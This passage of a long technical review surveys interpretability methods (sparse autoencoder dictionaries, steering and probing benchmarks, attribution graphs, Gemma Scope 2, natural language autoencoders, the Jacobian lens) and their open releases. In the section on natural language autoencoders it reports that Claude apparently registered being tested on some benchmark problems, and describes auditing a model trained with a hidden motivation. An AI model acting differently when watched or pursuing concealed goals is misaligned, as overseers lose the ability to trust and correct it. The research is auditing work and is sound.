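| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results cast more doubt on the tests than on the features. A unit-length direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can still have a learned component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder in that version also trains normally, so the dictionaries were far from random. But a high interpretability score does not show that training found the model's own features, since directions kept close to random vectors score nearly as high.

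### Steering with a feature or with a prompt

If researchers cannot check features against a ground truth, they can still test whether the features are useful. One proposed use is steering, in which a researcher adds a feature's direction to the model's activations to make the model talk about a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with simpler ways of getting the same result.

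AxBench tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, which should have favoured the dictionaries. GPT-4o mini wrote passages expressing each concept, and ordinary responses from the Gemma models served as negative examples. Each concept had 144 training examples, which together cost less than a cent.

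The simplest supervised method, difference in means, averages the activations of the positive and negative examples and subtracts:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the two sets of activations. A large dot product with $w$ suggests that the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations steers the model towards it.

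To score steering, Wu and colleagues gave each steered model ten ordinary instructions per concept. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best using half of the instructions, and reported results on the other half. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

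$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of zero makes the score zero. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

Detection scores are AUCs, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages over both models were:

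| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the paper's own supervised method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

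The two SAE rows help separate the quality of the dictionary from the quality of its labels. When the team used the training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a suitable feature, but selecting by the published labels gave the wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic labels lean towards single words and miss abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the poor results. The word-counting classifier did almost as well as the features picked from training examples, so the detection task may not have required much beyond vocabulary.

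Better selection of features by what activates them did not help with steering, since a feature that responds to a concept does not necessarily produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated dictionaries. With their own supervised procedure for choosing and labelling features, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's LoRA result. This is a large improvement, though LoRA scored well below prompting in AxBench. Using supervision also gives up some of the appeal of dictionaries, which is that they find concepts without labelled examples.

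### Detecting concepts the model already represents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection on much more varied material. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether one statement follows from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and they repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

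For each task, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of every example and ran it through the dictionary. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, then trained a classifier on those features. They compared this classifier with five standard ones trained directly on the model's activations.

The team chose the method for each task by its score on separate validation data, as a practitioner who did not know the test results would. Trying many dictionaries and reporting the best test score would have overstated the method's performance. The team ran this selection with and without SAE classifiers among the options and compared the test scores. Adding the SAE classifiers made average performance slightly worse, even though the procedure chose one on 14 of the 113 tasks.

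A dictionary is unlikely to help ordinary classifiers much when data is plentiful and balanced, so Kantamneni and colleagues made the tasks harder. They used as few as two training examples, made one class rare, or gave up to half of the examples the wrong label. Dictionaries did not improve average results under any of these conditions. They also generalised worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, when the test prompts differed from the training prompts in language or style.

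One of these failures involves feature 122774 of a Gemma Scope dictionary, a feature that detects mentions of living rooms. Its AUC was 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French translations of them, and it did not respond at all to the French phrase for "living room". Someone who knew only its label and its English examples would have overestimated what it detects.

The study also shows how a weak comparison can make dictionaries look good. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for dictionaries in October 2024, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE classifiers outperformed the competing classifiers on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when the competing classifiers could also use the whole prompt. In *takeaways from our recent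 work on sae probing*, two of the researchers write that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong alternative.

Across eight dictionary designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to safety work, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They expected dictionaries to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts because a classifier with only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

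Their 4,046 training examples were a mix of harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. The generalisation test used different datasets and jailbreaks. It also included harmful-looking prompts with an innocent purpose, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous instruction.

A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version scored an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted those examples well but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better.

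The fault may lie with the dictionary or with the assumption that "harmful intent" is a basic concept in the model. Another result suggests the dictionary is at least partly responsible. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on activations rebuilt by the Gemma Scope dictionary, AUC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048. A probe can use any direction in an activation, so the dictionary must have lost some relevant information.

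Dictionaries did help the team find a flaw in the data. While examining features that separated the harmful from the harmless requests, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by checking the punctuation. The team cleaned the data before the main experiment. They point out that their comparison understates the value of the dictionaries because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaning.

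Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar success with CoLA, a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature did not match many of the labels, and the sentences it flagged often contained errors. A panel of three language models judged about 25% of the labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels.

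Simpler methods could also have found both problems. Kantamneni and colleagues identified the CoLA errors with logistic regression, and they found a punctuation clue in another dataset by checking which text most strongly activated an ordinary classifier. But researchers must decide what to look for before they train a linear probe, whereas a dictionary gives them a list of candidates. Smith and colleagues concluded that dictionaries remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, although they gave basic research on them a lower priority. A dictionary with gaps and unstable features can still provide exploratory leads, provided that researchers then test those leads another way.

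### A benchmark that compares units directly

AxBench and the detection studies leave open whether dictionaries divide activations into better pieces for studying a model's internal steps. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested this, along with methods for finding circuits.

They evaluated four open-weight models, chosen for their range of sizes, families, abilities and prominence in earlier research. The figures are accuracies on two of the benchmark's tasks:

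| Model | Reason for including it | Indirect objects | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generally capable | 71% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Generally capable | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Good for its size, little studied | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-2 small | Extensively studied | 92% | 3% |

Explaining how a model solves a task makes sense only if the model can solve it, so GPT-2 small was useful for only one task, the indirect-object sentences it was already known for. The team chose both well-studied tasks and two multiple-choice tasks that few or no researchers had analysed. They also trained a small model with a known circuit for one of the circuit tests.

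The first track scores methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so researchers cannot pick the size that favours their method. One summary score is higher for circuits that perform the task well. Another measures how far faithfulness is from 1, so it penalises circuits that exaggerate the behaviour as well as those that fall short of it.

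Refined forms of attribution patching did best overall. Patching every connection individually gave the best result on GPT-2 small, with an average distance of 0.02, but scored 0.49 on Qwen 2.5, where the refined methods scored 0.01 to 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they used too few examples for this slow, exact method. Someone who had tested only GPT-2 small would have recommended the wrong method for Qwen. Transcoders had similarly beaten ordinary dictionaries on GPT-2 small but lost to them on Gemma 2 2B.

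The second track concerns where a model stores an intermediate result. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the model might first work out that the fourth option is correct and then look up its letter. To test a proposed location for "fourth", the researcher takes a prompt whose correct answer is the second option and copies the values of the units at that location into the model's run on the original prompt. If the location is right, the model should now give the letter of the original prompt's second option. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted output.

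Mueller and colleagues compared five choices of unit. Distributed alignment search, the supervised method, learns new directions for each variable. For neurons, principal components and SAE features, the same training procedure selected which existing units to swap. "Neuron" here means any single dimension of an activation vector, not only the MLP neurons described earlier. The last option swaps the whole vector. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers:

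| Intermediate result | Supervised directions | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's letter (easy science questions) | 88 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 63 |
| Answer's position (easy science questions) | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| Carried digit in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |

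SAE features generally did no better than neurons and often did worse. At the best single layer, they beat neurons by one point on both a city's continent and its language. These results are stronger evidence against the released dictionaries than AxBench's, because the comparison does not depend on anyone's labels and gives both kinds of unit the same supervision. But it relies on the researchers' guess about the steps the model takes. All the methods were near chance on the carried digit in Gemma, possibly because the model does not add by carrying. The benchmark has no SAE result for GPT-2 small.

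### Using base-model dictionaries on chat models

Most released dictionaries come from base models, but many researchers want to study how a chat model refuses requests or follows instructions. Wu and colleagues followed what they call common practice and used base dictionaries on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, because no chat dictionaries existed for it. The mismatch is unlikely to explain their low SAE steering scores, since scores were about as low on the 9B model, for which Gemma Scope includes chat dictionaries at the layers they tested.

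Some direct evidence supports using a base model's dictionary on the chat version. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) replaced activations with a base dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted web text. The loss rose by 0.863 in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and by 0.886 in the chat version, so moving the dictionary to the chat model added little to the loss caused by using it at all. But web text contains few conversations, so the test could easily miss features that matter only when the model is talking to a user.

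Smith and colleagues found signs of such a gap. Google had trained Gemma Scope's chat dictionaries on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without real replies from the model. Further training on conversations made the dictionaries better at detecting harmful requests, but they made up only about half of their shortfall against the linear probe. Training new dictionaries entirely on chat data worked about as well but takes much more compute, so the team recommends training a base dictionary a little more on chats.

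Company researchers also use dictionaries trained on one version of a model to study other versions. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained a dictionary with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, then used it to examine conversations with versions that had been trained further.

Researchers can study what chat training adds by training a crosscoder, a single dictionary for the base and chat models in which each feature has a separate direction in each model. A feature whose base-model direction has almost no length appears to come from chat training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that some of these features are artefacts. The sparsity penalty can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero even though the base model represents the concept, or the crosscoder can represent the same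 concept in the base model with a different combination of features. The paper tests for these artefacts by measuring how well a feature's chat-model direction helps reconstruct the base model's activations. If it helps substantially, the feature is not specific to chat.

### What users can check

Outsiders could carry out most of these tests because Google, the Fudan group and others had released the dictionaries' weights. Chanin and colleagues could examine hundreds of dictionaries without training them, while Wu and colleagues stopped at the 9B model because the feature labels for Gemma 2 27B were not public. Some of the critics had also helped make the dictionaries, including Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who worked on Gemma Scope and on both the MIT-led detection study and DeepMind's negative results. Outsiders cannot check whether Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature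 misses some mentions of the bridge, or whether it would reappear if the dictionary were trained with another seed. The longer list of known faults in open dictionaries is therefore not evidence that closed ones are better.

Anyone who bases a finding on a downloaded dictionary can run three checks:

1. Repeat the analysis with a second dictionary for the same layer, trained from a different seed. Two Gemma Scope dictionaries do not meet this condition, so the user may have to train one. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single A100 graphics processor for each of theirs. Individual features may not match, but the conclusion should survive.
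2. Train a dictionary with fixed random directions on the same activations and run the same analysis. If it supports the conclusion equally well, the result is not evidence that the original dictionary found the model's own features.
3. Label a hundred or so examples and compare the feature with a linear probe or a difference in means. The examples that the probe catches and the feature misses will show where absorption may have occurred. Some of them should be in another language or format, since the "living room" feature looked almost perfect until the prompts were in French.

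## Lab circuit-tracing tools and larger dictionaries on open models, 2025–2026

The tests of released dictionaries mostly examined features one at a time, while Anthropic used dictionary features to follow a model's computation from the prompt to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), published on March 27, 2025, described the method, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model. Two months later, Anthropic released a version for open models. It also released open-model versions of two later methods for reading activations. Google trained a much larger set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models.

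### Replacing a model's MLPs

Anthropic's method starts from transcoders, the sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. If a model builds up the same feature over several layers, a separate transcoder at each layer represents it several times, which fills the explanation with near-duplicates. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one:

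$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the directions those features write at layer $\ell$. A model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ of these matrices, so a 26-layer model such as Gemma 2 2B needs 351, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders.

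Ameisen and colleagues then built a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads but uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement with the largest CLT matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the team excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees this often is a poor substitute for the model. It disagrees partly because errors at one layer add to the errors at the next.

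For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. At every layer and token, subtract the CLT's prediction from the real MLP output, and add the difference back as a fixed error term. If the MLP adds 5.0 in some direction and the CLT predicts 4.2, the error term is 0.8.
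3. Fix the attention weights at their saved values, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its vectors.

The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match even for a very bad CLT, so it is not evidence that the CLT captures the right mechanism. The corrections are useful because they make each feature's direct effect on later features linear, so researchers can add up the effects.

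### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a map of these effects on a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the direct effect of one unit of it on the target, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.

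Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer "8", a model might first work out that the animal is a spider. With made-up numbers, part of the graph could look like this:

| From | To | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "webs" feature | "spider" feature | 3 × 0.8 | 2.4 |
| "animal" feature | "spider" feature | 2 × 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Error terms | "spider" feature | | 0.4 |
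| "spider" feature | Logit of "8" | 3.6 × 0.5 | 1.8 |
| "legs" feature | Logit of "8" | 2 × 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "webs" feature | Logit of "8" | 3 × 0.1 | 0.3 |

The first three edges add up to 3.6, which is the "spider" feature's activation if it exceeds the feature's threshold. "Spider" then supplies 1.8 of the 3.3 that reaches the answer. The graph therefore suggests that the model takes two steps, with a weak shortcut from "webs" to "8". A ninth of the "spider" activation comes from error terms, which have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace that part further back.

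The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, a researcher suppresses "spider" in that model and checks whether the logit of "8" falls. Ameisen and colleagues found that such interventions generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations.

Real graphs are far larger. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The team removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and causes a 20% reduction in the share of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain, so researchers group similar features by hand.

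The graphs can also show what information an attention head moved between tokens, but not why the head attended where it did. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Anthropic's 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote its first letter, to the answer. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the method holds fixed.

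### The open-source version

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version for open models on May 29, nine weeks after the original papers. Outside researchers in the Anthropic Fellows programme led the work with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Their library, *circuit-tracer*, computes the graph for a prompt and displays it in the browser interface Anthropic had used. Users can then set features to chosen values and see how the output changes.

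Anthropic's open-source circuit-tracing tool first covered Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Both are much weaker than Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant whose size Anthropic has not published. Gemma 2 2B got about a fifth of the easy science questions in the MIB benchmark wrong. The available dictionaries were often smaller too. A set of transcoders with 16K features in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers has about 426,000 features, while Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million.

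With the library, outsiders can run the whole analysis on a supported model, including the interventions. They cannot regenerate or test any of the Haiku graphs, because Anthropic has released neither the model nor its CLT. So if a two-step path appears in Haiku's graph but not in Gemma's, they cannot easily tell whether the models work differently or Gemma's smaller dictionary missed the middle step.

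The library also requires ready-made transcoders, so researchers who want to study another model have to find or train a set. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a publicly and charitably funded library, trains CLTs and builds graphs from them. Ameisen and colleagues note that ordinary transcoders, or even neurons, can also produce useful graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used ordinary transcoders for models that process both images and text, and relied on human experts to reduce each graph to a circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) aims to reduce this work by grouping related features automatically.

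### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced dictionaries for all ten Gemma 3 models, the base and chat versions of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Callum McDougall, who co-wrote "Circuit Tracing", led the project.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries at every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All Gemma 3 sizes |
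| Chat models | Three layers of the 9B model | Every layer of every size |
| Transcoders | 2B model only | Every layer of every size |
| Dictionaries spanning several layers | None | Crosscoders at all sizes, CLTs for 270M and 1B |
| Random seeds | One | Several, for selected dictionaries |

At every layer, users can choose between 16K and 262K features and between two levels of sparsity. Four layers of each model have a wider selection, with up to a million features for the residual stream.

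Two of the changes address known problems with the first release, which used only one random seed and included chat dictionaries trained without real replies. Google DeepMind has now trained some of the dictionaries at the four selected layers with different seeds. For the chat dictionaries, it took user prompts from two public collections, generated replies with the Gemma models, and trained the base dictionaries further on the resulting conversations. The base dictionaries were trained on text similar to Gemma 3's own training data, which Google has not published.

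The scale of the release is easiest to see from one part of it. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions, so a residual-stream dictionary with 262,144 features has

$$2 \times 5{,}376 \times 262{,}144 \approx 2.8 \text{ billion weights}$$

The base and chat models each have such dictionaries at two sparsity levels for each of 62 layers, which makes 248 dictionaries with about 700 billion weights in total. The dictionaries of the same width for the MLP outputs add about 700 billion more, which already brings the total to about 1.4 trillion.

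Google trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, because a CLT's weight count grows with the square of the number of layers. Gemma 3 27B would need 1,953 decoder matrices, compared with 62 for ordinary transcoders. Even for the small models, Google saved time by initializing each CLT with features from finished single-layer dictionaries, skipping any feature too similar to one already chosen from an earlier layer.

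The technical paper compares graphs from the CLT and from ordinary transcoders on Gemma 3 1B, using a close variant of Anthropic's acronym prompt. The CLT needed fewer features to account for the same share of the influence on the answer, as Anthropic had also found. Researchers tracing circuits in the 4B, 12B or 27B model, however, have to use Google's ordinary transcoders. Google suggests using 16K features instead of 262K for these larger models, because computing the graphs can take a lot of compute. The most capable models therefore get less compact graphs and often smaller dictionaries. Neuronpedia (2026) added circuit tracing for Gemma 3 to its website in early 2026.

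### Matryoshka training

Google also used Matryoshka training, the nested design meant to reduce feature absorption, the gaps that specific features leave in general ones. It puts the features in a fixed order and adds up the reconstruction errors of the first $m$ features for several values of $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat{h}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

In the earlier example, "short" produced the activation $s + t$, the sum of perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and for the word itself. Suppose training scores the first feature alone as well as the full pair, and the penalty is 0.1 for each active feature. The losses on "short" are:

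| Dictionary | Error, first feature only | Error, both features | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, and a separate feature for $t$ | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| $s$ with a gap at "short", and a merged feature | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary training does not count the error of the first feature alone, so it favours the second dictionary, at 0.1 against 0.2. Under Matryoshka training, the gap adds more to the loss than it removes.

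Google DeepMind's announcement cites earlier evidence that this reduces absorption, but the technical paper does not measure absorption in the new dictionaries. It reports only that features early in the order are active more often than later ones, as expected if they are more general. Outsiders can measure absorption by running the first-letter test on the released weights.

### Natural language autoencoders

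Dictionary features still need labels, and attribution graphs need someone to interpret them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and describes it in text. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

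The team trains the two parts in stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many truncated texts and summarises what a language model would need to know to continue each one. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explain 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations.
2. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions $z$ of each new activation $h$. The reconstructor $R$ turns each description into an activation, and the description earns a reward based on the error:

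$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

3. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its own error. The finished NLAs explain 60 to 80% of the variation.

The reward depends only on the reconstruction, so a description can score well without being true or even readable. When the team skipped the first stage in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Descriptions from finished NLAs also contain false details, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" attributed to a text that did not include it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them with other methods.

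One check used a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 would normally end with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, turned both versions into activations with the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time. This is decent evidence that the description captured something the model uses, but it doesn't show that every sentence in the description was correct.

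Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders* (NLAs) on May 7, 2026, along with training code, trained NLAs for several open models and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. A commenter in an online discussion of the release listed the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. The trained NLAs spare outsiders a lot of computing, since the reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. A trained NLA still generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so running it over a whole long transcript is impractical.

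Outsiders cannot repeat the main safety results, which concern Claude models. For example, NLA descriptions suggested that on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, Claude registered that it was being tested. In another experiment, an AI agent had to find the hidden motivation that researchers trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools.

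### The Jacobian lens

Two months later, Anthropic published a tool that is much cheaper to build. An older technique, the logit lens, multiplies an activation from the middle of a model by the matrix that normally produces the output logits, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The result is a ranked list of tokens, but in early layers the list is mostly nonsense because later layers change how the model represents information. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this with a matrix that estimates the average effect of the later layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) defines it as

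$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The fraction is the rate at which the final-layer vector at token $t'$ changes when the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ changes slightly. For example, if a change of 0.01 in some direction moves the final vector by 0.03 on one prompt and by 0.01 on another, the rates are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. Anthropic averaged over 1,000 prompts, and over the current token and all later ones, so the lens picks up both the next word and words the model might produce later. $W_U$ is the usual output matrix, and "norm" is the model's final rescaling step. The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token.

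Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test that asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens listed "spider" partway through Claude's layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, Claude answered "6" instead of "8".

Anthropic released its code and a demonstration on open models on the day of publication, July 6, 2026. It had sent a draft to Neel Nanda, who worked with two scholars from the MATS training programme to try to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda reports that the core claims held up but several experiments did not replicate. The lens found the English words behind foreign-language prompts and the correct spellings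 of misspelled words. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

On two-step questions, replacing the middle step changed Qwen's answers, but directly replacing the answer worked better every time. The direction for "France" may resemble the one for "Paris", in which case swapping it would affect the answer even if the model never used France as a separate step. Anthropic had ruled this out for Claude by showing that, in the relevant layers, swapping the middle step worked much better than swapping the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to distinguish the two explanations.

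Nanda's team built its lens from only 25 short passages, and Anthropic's own tests indicate that 10 work almost as well as 1,000. The team used four passages to build a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight H200 processors. Building a lens takes so little computing time that outsiders can make their own. *jspace lenses*, for instance, offers them for Qwen 3.6 27B and four Gemma 4 models, built with Anthropic's code.

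Smaller models may be less suitable for the J-lens. In *J-lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, and building it from five times as much text made little difference. *R-lens* (2026) introduced a variant of the J-lens that holds some nonlinear steps fixed when computing the rates of change, to limit the errors that build up on the way back to early layers. The variant had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest models tested and the largest advantage on the biggest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens first showed "Japan" at layer 2, and the J-lens at layer 14.

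Anthropic then adopted this improvement in the J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented in *Circuits Updates* in October as preliminary work from the Fellows programme. The lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, averages each cluster separately, and combines the averages with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor results. It also uses the R-lens calculation and filters out irrelevant tokens. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code, the lenses and a demonstration on Qwen 3.6 27B.

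### The delay before open releases

Anthropic had released no dictionaries with its 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, but its later methods reached open models quickly:

| Method | Claude models in the original work | Published | Released for open models | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | 3.5 Haiku | March 27, 2025 | May 29, 2025 | 63 days |
| Natural language autoencoders | Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | May 7, 2026 | May 7, 2026 | None |
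| Jacobian lens | Sonnet 4.5 and others | July 6, 2026 | July 6, 2026 | None |

These dates understate Anthropic's head start, because the company can use a method internally before publishing it. It had already used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing that model. Open versions can take longer when they require expensive training. Google released its CLTs for Gemma 3 about nine months after Anthropic described the design.

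Ideas have also moved from open models to closed ones. Ameisen and colleagues credit the core logic of their graphs to Dunefsky and colleagues, who developed it on GPT-2 small and Pythia. Chalnev independently arrived at a method much like NLAs at about the same time as Anthropic. Fudan University's OpenMOSS team, which Neuronpedia lists among its featured releases, has worked on circuit tracing with interpretable attention, which Anthropic's original graphs left out. The Fellows programme further blurs the distinction between lab and outside research, since Kit Fraser-Taliente was a fellow when he invented the original version of NLAs.

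## Whether findings from small open models hold in frontier systems

Outsiders can now run many of the AI companies' methods, but only on open models, and they often hope to learn something about frontier models too. How reasonable that hope is depends on what they expect to carry over. The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" offers four candidates:

| What might transfer | In the GPT-2 small example |
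|---|---|
| A specific circuit | The same types of attention heads, at similar depths, connected in the same way |
| An algorithm | Detect the repeated name, turn attention away from it, and copy the other name |
| A kind of feature | A signal meaning "this name has appeared before" |
| A method | Path patching, which found the circuit |

A research method, the steps a model follows, and the specific circuit that carries out those steps can each transfer to another model without the others. Another model might follow the same steps with different attention heads, or path patching might work well on it but uncover different steps. The evidence for transfer is strongest for methods and weakest for specific circuits, and most of that evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

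### Circuit analysis at 70 billion parameters

Google DeepMind ran an early test by applying methods from small-model research to its own closed model Chinchilla (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*). Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, while GPT-2 small has 144 heads.

"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" studies how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. It focuses on how the model gets from the right answer to the letter A, B, C or D, leaving aside how the model knows the answer. Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do this. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the rate of guessing, while the full model scored 68%.

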